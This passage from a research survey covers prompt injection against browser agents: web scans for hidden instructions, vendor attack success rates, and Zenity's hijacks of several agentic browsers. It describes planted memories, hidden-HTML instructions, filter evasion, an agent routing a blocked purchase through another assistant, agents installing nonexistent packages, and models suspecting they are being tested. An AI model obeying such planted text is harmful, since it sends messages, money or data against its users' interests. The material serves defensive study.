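The memory controls in ChatGPT and Gemini, such as Gemini's notices about new memories and ChatGPT's settings for deleting old ones, are useful but rely heavily on the user, who has to notice that an ordinary-looking invoice address is wrong, perhaps weeks after the agent saved it. Showing each entry's source and date would make that easier. Turning memory off prevents later sessions from using a planted entry but also removes everything the user wanted the agent to remember. None of these controls limits what the agent can do based on a saved memory, which is the most important protection for payments and emails.

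### How much usefulness is worth giving up?

Agents that use memory more freely are easier to attack. In Dash and colleagues' tests, Hermes saved planted content in 67% of cases and later followed 65% of what it had saved. The more cautious OpenClaw saved 34% and followed 17%. But Hermes always has its memory in context, so it is less likely to overlook information the user wanted it to have.

For most browser agents, the best compromise is probably to let them save and discuss information from web pages but not use it to choose a payee or an email recipient. Even the low rates that MemoryDojo measured with fuller memories are too high for payments. The user would have to confirm an address only when it had no trusted source, which would be a minor interruption for most people. CaMeL, which tracks the sources of data within a single task, applies a similar rule to an agent's actions.

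Limiting an agent's actions does little to prevent bad advice. If a planted memory makes an agent recommend a dishonest supplier, the agent may never take an action that the software flags as sensitive. A record of where the memory came from can still help if the agent tells the user the source. For example, "A page you visited in March described this company as the official provider" gives the user a reason to check.

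## How common are hidden instructions on the public web?

Hidden instructions for AI systems are rare on the public web. A search of 1.2 billion pages found them on about 8 in every million. Site owners wrote most of them, often to confuse or turn away bots. A few pages contain instructions for an agent to send money to a stranger, but none of the scans published in 2026 documents a victim. The scans searched public pages for familiar phrases, so they would miss many of the attacks in the earlier sections.

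### A search of 1.2 billion pages

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They processed about half of its October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. The search had four steps:

1. The team collected phrases from published attacks, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, and swapped in synonyms. This gave 3,963 phrases.
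2. A program searched each page for all the phrases at once.
3. The team grouped matches that had the same phrase, surrounding text and position in the page, so that one decision could cover many copies.
4. Two reviewers decided whether the text in each group was addressed to a model or merely quoted, for example in a tutorial.

The researchers made an exception for HTTP headers, the information a server sends with a page. They accepted every match there because such phrases are very unlikely to appear in a header by accident.

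The search of Common Crawl produced 27,860 matches, of which the team confirmed 12,075 on 9,676 pages. More than half of the matches were therefore false alarms. The team added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 on 11,722 pages. It had asked those two services only for matches, so the rate has to come from Common Crawl alone:

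9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 pages per million

The 9,676 pages were on 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000. An agent that opened 50 random pages a day would come across one of these injections about once every seven years. But browsing isn't random, and an attacker can target pages that people are likely to search for.

Most of these instructions had been online for a long time. Of the pages the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then. The rate was lowest among the 10,000 most popular sites.

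#### What a keyword search misses

Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the confirmed injections, and 99% of the injections openly try to replace the model's task. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that defences should start with these patterns. That is sensible for the injections they found, but their search was bound to find mostly this kind because many of the search phrases were commands to drop earlier instructions. A false fact meant for an agent's memory contains no such phrase, and neither does an ordinary sign-in notice with a harmful button.

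The search also can't detect words inside images, and it would miss most instructions in other languages. It wouldn't find a HashJack instruction either, because the archived copy of a page doesn't include the fragment that an attacker adds to a link. The team describes its count as a lower bound for explicit, text-based injections.

### Where the instructions were

About 70% of the 15,387 injections were in places that a browser never displays.

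| Location | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51.3% |
| Structured data, written mainly for search engines | 1,996 | 13.0% |
| Comments in the page's code | 675 | 4.4% |
| Page metadata, including titles | 221 | 1.4% |
| Ordinary page elements | 4,608 | 29.9% |

In January 2026, the team opened the pages from the last row in a real browser. It found 2,703 injections that the page's styling hid and 236 that a person could see. Most of the other injections had disappeared since October.

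The first row matters most for browser agents because an agent that works from a screenshot, the DOM or the accessibility tree doesn't normally receive HTTP headers, so half of these injections wouldn't enter its context. Those injections are more likely to reach a program that downloads the server's whole response and passes it to a model.

### Site owners and attackers

In Common Crawl, 80.6% of the injections came from site operators. Another 17.6% were in material supplied by others, such as job advertisements. Only 220 (1.8%) were in comments and similar posts, which is how Brave delivered its injection to Comet.

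The next table sorts all 15,387 injections by apparent aim. Some had more than one.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Restrict the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose a visitor as a bot | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
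| Extract secrets | 13 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify the second and third aims as defensive. For example, a musician might forbid AI companies from training on a song, or an employer might ask any AI system filling in a job application to include a certain phrase.

They class disruption as offensive, but I think much of it is also self-defence. The most common template is a request for random numbers, and one version also includes terms for companies that train AI on the site. A site owner has a reason to write this if they want to spoil the data collected by scrapers, which are programs that copy pages in bulk.

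An instruction is easier to judge by what would happen to a user whose agent followed it. Random numbers would ruin a summary and do little else. But 157 of the disruptive injections contained commands, some to delete files or database tables. Site owners may have meant to punish scrapers, but a customer's agent would read the same text.

### Why page structure helps

The team also tested whether models follow these instructions. It sampled 100 different injections, each with the page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, which gave 5,200 trials.

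| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A structured snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The server's raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate was 8.0%, for models with up to 8 billion parameters reading plain text. For the other groups of models, the rate on plain text was 2.4–3.4%.

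Markup helps because it shows the model how the page treats each piece of text. Here is part of a page about tea, with a description in place of the hidden instruction:

```
<p>Steep green tea for two minutes.</p>
<div style="display:none">[instruction to AI readers]</div>
<p>Use cooler water than for black tea.</p>
```

A model that reads the HTML can detect that the page hides the middle line from people, which is a good reason to distrust that line. A simple text extractor removes the tags and leaves three sentences in a row, so the instruction looks like part of the article.

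HTML and raw responses are long, and some models failed because the page didn't fit in their context. These failures explain only part of the difference. Leaving out the failed trials raises the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text. Snapshots rarely caused failures, but they may omit some hidden text, in which case the model never received it.

Recognising an injection didn't always protect the model. In six trials, the model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

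The low rates are consistent with Ye and colleagues' suggestion that models have memorised what common attacks look like, since most of these injections use familiar wording. The test involved only summaries, so it can't show how often an agent with access to email or payments would act on such text.

### Google's scan and the rise in malicious cases

Google published its own search of Common Crawl in April 2026. It looked for well-known phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each one was out of place in its page, and then had people check the results. Google sorted what it found into six groups:

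- **Pranks**, such as an instruction to talk like a bird.
- **Guidance**, such as a request to add relevant context to a summary.
- **Search manipulation**, in which a business asks AI systems to recommend it over others.
- **Deterrence**, including one page that sends AI readers to a second page of endless text.
- **Data theft**, in a small number of cases. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, some of these asked for login details by email.
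- **Destruction**, such as commands to delete all the files on a user's computer.

Google found little sophistication in the hidden instructions. The attempts at data theft generally didn't use the methods researchers had published in 2025, and one was clearly a site owner's experiment.

Google reports that the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it doesn't give the counts. The same percentage could describe a rise from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600, so it is evidence of growing interest but doesn't show that the threat is common.

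### Unit 42's cases

The Common Crawl scans provide little information about individual attackers. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes 13 cases from the company's own web monitoring, several of them clearly criminal.

The most elaborate example was a scam ad for "military" glasses, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the ad. Some used invisible text, some were encoded, and some appeared only after code on the page had run. The attacker had labelled the methods in the code. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a working AI ad reviewer.

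Other pages targeted agents that can spend money. One contained an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, another to buy running shoes, and a third to make a donation. A fake betting site included a request to be treated as the only official one. Unit 42's list also includes milder cases, such as a personal site with a request for AI recruiters to rate its owner as extremely qualified.

Of all the injections Unit 42 detected, 28.6% were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 6.2% to trigger an unauthorised payment. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages it examined, so these shares don't indicate how common pages with injections are.

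Unit 42 found that 37.8% of the injections it collected were in plain, visible text, a far larger share than Khodayari and colleagues found. The two collections differ too much to explain the gap with confidence, but a filter that looks only for hidden text would miss many of Unit 42's cases.

### What the scans can't see

Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling, so it excludes most social media. Google plans a separate study of social media because researchers have already seen injections there.

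Browser agents do much of their work in places that public crawlers cannot reach, such as inboxes, private messages and company documents. An injection emailed to one person leaves nothing on the public web, and neither does a targeted link like the one in HashJack. Microsoft found the links behind AI Recommendation Poisoning by searching email traffic.

A site can also recognise an AI agent and show it a different page from the one a crawler receives, which Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge their method would miss. An archive of page code can miss text that a script decodes only after the page loads, as on the scam page for glasses.

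The rate of 8 pages per million is therefore a fair guide to how often an agent might encounter hidden instructions on ordinary public pages, at least when they are explicit commands. It does not measure how likely an email is to contain such a command.

### Counts and losses later in 2026

Later scans also found few genuine attempts. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 copies of llms.txt, a file in which a site can describe itself to language models. The search flagged ten files as classic injections, but six were false alarms. The other four included a researcher's trap and a request that the model become a catgirl. Another 102 files contained promotional instructions, such as to always recommend the company's product.

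*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports a scan of 217 million web responses for the security company Signals Corps. The scan found 7,959 sites that sent headers addressed to AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. One header contained an instruction for the model to answer "meow", according to IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*.

The clearest signs of organised crime come from Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report on two live campaigns. In one, the attacker created a fake software documentation page and filled it with search terms so that agents would find it. Hidden text on the page presented a $3 licence as the way to fix an error. The attacker's GitHub account linked to ten such sites, including the running-shoe site from Unit 42's list. In the other campaign, a copy of a cryptocurrency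 site included instructions for models to rank it first.

In a Zscaler test that used no real money, four of 26 models made the payment. Zscaler's report doesn't support the claim in the OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), that the campaigns caused financial losses. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the page requested, and Zscaler suggests that they may have come from earlier attacks.

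There is better evidence that agents inside real companies act on instructions from the web, although these instructions weren't hidden. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu* reports that Israeli researchers checked llms.txt files from 6,214 company domains and found risky instructions in 120 of them, including commands to install software packages that didn't exist. The researchers registered some of the missing names and uploaded harmless code that reported back when it ran. Within an hour they received a signal from a Fortune 500 company, and dozens more followed from other systems. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes were among the agents that had installed the packages.

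The documentation of Clerk, a company that provides sign-in software, named one of the missing packages. A stranger registered that name and used it to distribute malware. Clerk has since corrected the file, but it is not known whether any agent installed the malware before then.

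## How well do current browser agents resist these attacks?

The best-defended agents now resist almost every attack in their developers' own tests, but outside researchers have still hijacked products from every large company they tried. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when its model Claude Opus 5 ran with the strongest safeguards. Twelve days later, the security company Zenity presented more than 20 flaws in browser products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity.

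Both results can be right, because Zenity reported its attacks on Anthropic's product about six months before Opus 5 came out, and no fixed set of scenarios covers everything an attacker might try.

### Anthropic's percentages

In August 2025, Anthropic reported its first figure for its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, a 23.6% attack success rate without mitigations. The later figures come from three different tests. The November 2025 row is from Anthropic's post on browser use, the February 2026 row is from VentureBeat's account of the Opus 4.6 system card, and the July rows are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.

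| Published | Model and surface | Attacker | What the rate counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5, Claude for Chrome | Program combining known techniques, 100 attempts per environment | Attacks the model encountered | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Up to 200 attempts | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
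| July 2026 | Opus 4.8, Claude Cowork | Professional red-teamers' attacks, 10 attempts per scenario | Attempts | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5, Claude Cowork | The same | Attempts | 3.70% | 0% |

Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Claude Cowork is an Anthropic product that can use a browser. The July rates are for models with extended thinking, which lets them reason at length before acting.

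The results in the "without safeguards" column are much worse for July than for November, more likely because the attacks improved than because Claude became easier to attack. The November attacker was a program that recombined known tricks, while the July test used attacks from professionals. Similarly, in coding tests, Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt in February, but attacks on the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time in July, when the attacker had trained on the test scenarios.

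The surfaces also differ, because an agent in a graphical interface may be operating any program, not only a browser. *Harness Matters* (2026), a study of web-agent security, warns that findings in this field are often specific to particular agents.

Comparisons within one test are much safer than comparisons across tests. In November, most of the improvement came from new safeguards rather than the model. Opus 4.5's attack success rate was 8.0% on its own, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. The older Sonnet 4.5 went from 13.8% to 10.8% and then to 1.9%. In July, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced the same scenarios, so the large improvement between them came from the model itself.

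A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to hijack. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 was hijacked in 29.7% of the July browser attempts, compared with 0.93% for the less capable Sonnet 5. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, may therefore not be as resistant as Opus 5. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, and its stricter safeguards are for cybersecurity and biology requests.

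Fable 5.2 may also be harder to evaluate. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, tests will underestimate its attack success rate. This is less of a worry for the July results, because Opus 5 voiced such suspicions less often than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5.

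### Why repeated attempts matter

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Here (1 − p) is the chance that one attempt fails, so (1 − p)^k is the chance that they all do. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The formula gives:

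- after 8 attempts: 1 − 0.822^8 ≈ 79%
- after 200 attempts: 1 − 0.822^200, which is more than 99.99%

The observed rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. The attacker needed 200 attempts to get as far as the formula predicts for eight.

The gap arises because 17.8% is an average over scenarios that differ in difficulty. An attacker may succeed often in one scenario and never in another, and repeating a hopeless attack doesn't help. The correct calculation applies the formula to each scenario separately and then takes the average:

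share of scenarios broken = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

where pᵢ is the chance of success per attempt in scenario i.

The published percentages fit a test with 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic used for computer use in July. Eleven out of 14 is 78.6%, and eight out of 14 is 57.1%, the rate with safeguards. If there were 14 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed in three of them, and attempts in the other 11 would have succeeded about 22.7% of the time on average. At that rate, at least one success in 200 attempts is almost certain if the 11 scenarios were similar to one another.

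The July system card gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success, so readers can see this clustering directly. Both figures are from tests without safeguards and with extended thinking.

| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken if attempts were independent | Scenarios actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browser, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 98% | 63% (81 of 129) |
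| Opus 5, browser, 10 attempts each | 3.70% | 31% | 9% (11 of 129) |
| Opus 5, graphical interface, 200 attempts each | 0.54% | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |

In the last test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded (0.54%), all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was 7.5%. A weakness concentrated in one scenario is far more useful to an attacker than a uniform 0.54% success rate, because they can focus their attempts there.

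An attacker on the web can reach many agents with one hostile page, so they don't need to try the same user repeatedly. If an attack works 0.08% of the time, the rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards, and 10,000 agents read the page, the attacker can expect about eight victims. This estimate doesn't require the attempts to be independent, but it does assume that the attack is as effective as those in the test and that nobody blocks the page first.

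### What the zero means

The 0% result for Opus 5 comes from 129 environments that Anthropic kept out of the model's training. In each one, the agent encountered the attack through a screenshot or by reading the page, and a program checked whether the attacker's goal had been reached. Anthropic chose environments where the agent would always see the attack, so the model could not score well by never encountering it.

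The safeguards in this test, called auto mode, have two layers:

1. **Probes** inspect what the agent's tools return and flag text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it.
2. **A classifier** inspects the agent's proposed actions and blocks those that look dangerous.

An attack has to get past both. Without auto mode, about 48 of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 5. With it, none did.

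The 129 test scenarios are too few to show that Opus 5 has solved prompt injection in the browser, as a headline in The Decoder suggested it may have. If they were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in the test would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, since 0.977^129 is about 5%. The 1,290 attempts don't lower that bound much, because ten attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Real attacks also aren't a random sample, because attackers look for scenarios that the test missed.

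Claude Cowork always uses probes, but auto mode is an additional setting. Anthropic didn't test probes alone in the browser, so users without auto mode can't tell where between 3.70% and 0% their risk lies. The results also don't separate the effect of the probes from that of the classifier, or show how often auto mode blocks something harmless. The retrained WARD filter also reached 0%, but it raised too many false alarms.

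Anthropic calls the evaluation adaptive, but its description doesn't make clear whether the red-teamers revised their attacks against auto mode or only against the models. This matters because SnapGuard did well in AdaptiveVPI only until the attacker adapted to it. Anthropic had not finished setting up its public bug bounty for Opus 5, in which outsiders attack the model directly.

### Models from different companies on the same attacks

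Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, built a benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. People competed to find attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. The benchmark contains 1,130 of their attacks that worked well across different models. Anthropic ran the benchmark and published the results in the Opus 5 system card.

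| Model | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Single attempts succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest GPT-5.6 model, and 0.2% of the time against Opus 5. Sol was barely more resistant than GPT-5.5, although it was more capable.

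Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison, but the set-up could have put its Claude models at a disadvantage, because they ran without extra safeguards while the others ran through their public services, which may have had some. The larger limitation is that the attacks were fixed in advance, so the results measure how well a model resists attacks that worked on other models, not how long it would withstand an attacker targeting it specifically.

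The Gray Swan benchmark is also a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks while browsing. Mythos 5 did better on it than Sonnet 5, and when Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it reported the best result up to that time. Yet in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks were about 30 times as likely to succeed against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5.

The July comparison doesn't include GPT-6 or GPT-6.2. GPT-6 Astra's score as a detector in Chen and colleagues' tests doesn't show how well these models resist attacks, because a model that can find injections when asked may still follow one while doing another task.

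### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI has described how it searches for attacks in more detail than how often they succeed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published in December, explains how the company trained a language model to attack the Atlas agent. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from its successes and failures. The attacker works in a loop:

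1. It proposes an injection, such as text for an email.
2. A simulator runs the Atlas agent on it.
3. The simulator returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times, before settling on a final version.

The third step gives OpenAI an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's full reasoning. When an attack fails, OpenAI's attacker can find out whether the agent noticed the injection, considered it or never reached it, while an outsider may learn only that the attack failed.

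In the published example, the attacker sent the user an email containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked Atlas to write an out-of-office reply. Atlas came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI reports that the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that the attacker used strategies not seen in the company's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against these attacks, released it to all Atlas users and strengthened the surrounding safeguards.

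The post gives no success rate from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much the update helped. OpenAI says prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Among other precautions, it advises users to browse logged out when a task doesn't need an account.

OpenAI has since retired Atlas and moved agentic browsing to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension, so results for Atlas describe a discontinued product.

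### What Google, Microsoft and Perplexity publish

None of these three companies appears to publish a series of attack success rates for its browser agent comparable with Anthropic's. Microsoft has described its methods, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists as hardened standing instructions, a technique called spotlighting, which separates untrusted input from the rest of the context, and a detector called Prompt Shields. This list can help developers choose what to build, but users can't learn from it how often attacks get through.

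BrowseSafe++, a benchmark to which Perplexity's researchers contributed, measures how well detectors catch injections. It doesn't measure how often attacks on agents succeed, since an agent might ignore an injection that the detector missed. Chen and colleagues have also built BrowseSafe-Adapt, which could measure this. It runs an agent on a page, observes what the agent does and rewrites the injection in response, much like OpenAI's attacker but without access to private reasoning.

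The best public evidence for Google is how it responded to outside reports. It declined to fix HashJack in Gemini but fixed everything Zenity reported.

### Zenity's attacks on five companies' products

Zenity (2026), which sells security for AI agents, reports that its attacks reached every major agentic browser it tested. It presented the findings at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August 2026. It gives no success rates, so the findings show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed.

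#### The WhatsApp message

The best-known demonstration began with a harmless request. A user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a post on X. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* and Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describe what followed:

1. A planted comment on X sent the agent to a page with hidden instructions.
2. The agent opened WhatsApp Web, where the user was already signed in.
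3. It read the list of contacts and sent each of them the same message.
4. The message invited them to sign up for the newsletter too.

The last step could spread the attack, because a contact who asked a vulnerable agent to sign up, rather than doing it by hand, would send the message on to their own contacts. The attack didn't exploit any flaw in WhatsApp or break its encryption.

Atlas had filters against injected instructions. Zenity bypassed them by disguising the text, mixing it with the user's actual request and misleading the agent about its situation. Mixing the two requests probably mattered most, because the user did want the agent to follow a link and fill in a form. The email tests in VPI-Bench showed a similar pattern.

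#### Purchases, files and passwords

In a second attack on Atlas, the agent put a tablet in the user's Amazon basket and added the attacker's delivery address. OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing the purchase, but they covered only its own actions. The agent then had Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, place the order.

In the attack on Claude in Chrome, an email contained hidden instructions. When the user asked for a summary of recent messages, the agent followed the instructions and ran the attacker's code in the signed-in session. According to SecurityWeek, the code could copy the inbox and share every file in the user's Google Drive. The agent could also wait for emailed sign-in codes and pass them on, which let the attacker take over Slack and X accounts. Brave's 2025 attack on Comet had used a sign-in code in much the same way.

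SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) gives results for the other products:

- **Comet:** a calendar invitation took over a whole computer in about five seconds, because Comet could read and write local files. The agent could also steal passwords from the user's 1Password account.
- **Edge with Copilot:** a calendar invitation sent the agent to a website that ran malware.
- **Chrome with Gemini:** the agent deleted rented servers on Amazon Web Services. Zenity couldn't make it touch local files and had trouble getting it to open a malicious address.

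The reports disagree about which product did best. The Indian Express's *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026) and Gulf News report that Atlas had the most protections. In SC Media's view, only Chrome with Gemini did well. The reports may be judging different things, since a product can have many safeguards and still let an attacker do more damage once they fail.

#### How the companies responded

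Google fixed all the flaws Zenity reported to it and paid a $1,000 reward. Perplexity fixed the flaw that exposed local files. SC Media reports that, for some flaws, the companies other than Google either could not reproduce the problem, didn't consider it worth fixing or already knew about it. Anthropic received Zenity's reports in December 2025 and January 2026 and classified them as "informative", a label that bug programmes usually give to reports they don't treat as vulnerabilities needing a fix.

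OpenAI learned of the Atlas flaws in January 2026. Its spokesperson said that "earlier this year, we deployed an update to address the issue", and that the protections extend to browsing in the new ChatGPT app. SecurityWeek, however, described the flaws as still unpatched, arguing that the attack relies on an agentic browser's basic function of reading web content and acting on it across signed-in sites. OpenAI may have blocked the demonstrated attack without removing the underlying weakness. Neither OpenAI nor SecurityWeek reported a retest after the update.

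### Company tests against outside attacks

A company test shows how many attempts failed as well as how many succeeded, and the company can repeat it on the next model. A demonstration like Zenity's shows only successes, and a single success might have taken an afternoon or several months. But it involves a product as people used it, with real websites, signed-in accounts and other companies' assistants such as Rufus, while a test environment contains only the attack routes that its designers thought of.

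Anthropic published its 1.4% rate for Claude for Chrome in November 2025, and Zenity reported its successful attack on the extension in the following two months. The results are consistent because 1.4% is not zero and Zenity was free to keep trying. A low average therefore gives little comfort to someone who faces a determined attacker. Zenity's result doesn't show that the same attack would work on the current product, Opus 5 with auto mode. Testing that would require running Zenity's attacks on it and letting the researchers revise them.

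Even a low attack success rate matters for a browser agent. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* explains that when an agent can read content from several sites at once, the barrier between those sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection.

### Images, fragments and memory in these tests

**Images.** The July browser test included attacks that the agent saw in screenshots, but the published rate combines them with attacks in page text. Anthropic's computer-use test is closer to a test of the visual route because the agent works through a graphical interface. Attacks still succeeded against Opus 5 in one of that test's 14 scenarios, even with probes. In November 2025, Anthropic also said its classifiers look for manipulated images and deceptive buttons, but it gave no separate results for either. Neither the browser test nor the computer-use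 test is described as including pixel attacks such as WebMirage. *Harness Matters* describes those attacks as a lesser practical risk because each is tailored to a particular model. This reasoning is fair for closed models but weaker for agents built on open ones.

None of these company results has a category for instructions in a web address. An agent that resists hostile instructions in page text might also resist them in a URL fragment, the part of the address after the #, but the browser may present the address to the model differently. Simonovich's failed HashJack attempts on Claude for Chrome and Atlas remain the most direct evidence for those two products.

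**Memory.** The browser results cover what happens when the agent reads an attack, but don't include a rate of harm in later sessions. OpenAI's resignation email example is a little closer to a memory attack because the email sat in the inbox until the user made a suitable request. But it was never stored in the agent's memory, and deleting the email would have removed the attack.

Zenity tested an attack closer to memory poisoning. SC Media reports that all the browsers were vulnerable to history poisoning, in which a malicious website moves quickly through many addresses so that the browser records visits the user never chose. When the user later asks the assistant about their browsing, it may describe an interest in extreme pornography or an embarrassing illness. The attack needs no planted command and the assistant does what the user asked, so a test that checks only whether an agent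 obeys an attacker would count this as a successful defence.

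## Can the browser limit the damage when an agent is deceived?

A browser can stop a deceived agent from opening unrelated sites, pressing buttons that the task doesn't need, or leaking private data through a web address. It can do much less when the attacker's goal looks like part of the user's task, or when the harm is a false answer.

These limits will probably still be needed as models improve. Google (2026) tells developers that it is "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) starts from the same premise. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company's software limits how much the worker can refund.

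According to OpenAI, an attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (an action that can cause harm). Filters for screenshots and addresses deal with the source. OpenAI doubts such filters are enough, because the most effective attacks now resemble the lies people tell each other. In one 2025 example, an email about a company restructuring asked the assistant to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance" system. The attack worked in 50% of tests with one user request.

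### Prismata: permissions for each part of a page

Prismata, a system from UC Berkeley, sits between the browser and the agent. It removes parts of the page that the task doesn't need and disables buttons that the agent shouldn't press. To decide which buttons those are, a model has to read the page, where an attacker's text could mislead it. Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Prismata*, reduce this risk by showing the model only a button's path through the DOM. Here are two simplified paths on a shopping site:

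```
page > account menu > settings > "Reset password"
page > product > "Customer reviews" > Eve's review > "Reply"
```

Suppose Alice asks her agent to order a bow tie, and Eve has posted a review telling agents to reset the user's password. Prismata then does the following:

1. **Decide which sources the task needs.** A model reads only Alice's request and chooses among content from the site's developer, other users, sellers and outside parties such as advertisers.
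2. **Check each control.** For every button, link and form field, a model reads the request and the control's path. Eve's review isn't on the path to "Reset password", so it can't influence the decision to disable that button.
3. **Label the content.** A model works down from the top of the page, one level at a time. It reads the heading "Customer reviews" before any review, so it can label everything below the heading as other users' content without reading Eve's text.
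4. **Prune or restrict.** Ordinary software removes content from sources the task doesn't need. If the task needs the reviews, it makes them read-only, so the agent can read them but can't press "Reply".
5. **Check the action.** The software rejects any click or typing aimed at an element that it has removed or restricted.

The second and third steps each give an element a permission level, and Prismata uses the lower one:

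permission = min(permission from the control check, permission from the content label)

An attacker therefore has to defeat both checks. That is possible if the attacker's text is on the path to a useful button and nothing earlier on the path reveals that an outsider wrote it.

Villa and colleagues looked for such places on 5,664 web pages. Of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, 1,086 (1.2%) were on the path to something an agent could click or fill in. In 94 of those cases (0.10% of the total), no heading or other clue came first. Most of the 94 involved ordinary links, and following a link shouldn't change anything on a well-built site. The other 15 were riskier. The counts are approximate because language models labelled the pages. The counts also reflect where untrusted content normally appears, but an attacker could look for the few unprotected places.

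#### Test results

Villa and colleagues tested Prismata on copies of shopping, forum and other sites, using an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini. The attacks were pop-ups containing an offer of a shortcut, a notice that the task was complete, or a command to the agent to ignore its instructions. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the planted content, for example by clicking a malicious link.

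| Test | Attack success rate, by run | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 29.9% → 26.6% |
| Shortcut | 63.9% → 2.1% | 11.2% → 24.4% |
| False completion | 92.5% → 0% | 2.3% → 24.8% |
| Ignore instructions | 100% → 0% | 0% → 19.9% |
| Average of the three attacks | 85.5% → 0.7% | 4.5% → 23.0% |

Each cell gives the result without Prismata, then with it. When there was no attack, Prismata reduced task completion by 3.3 percentage points, which is modest but amounts to about a ninth of the tasks this fairly weak agent could complete. In a separate test on 20 tasks, adaptive versions of the attacks succeeded 65–100% of the time without Prismata and never with it. Prismata raised model charges for the 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62.

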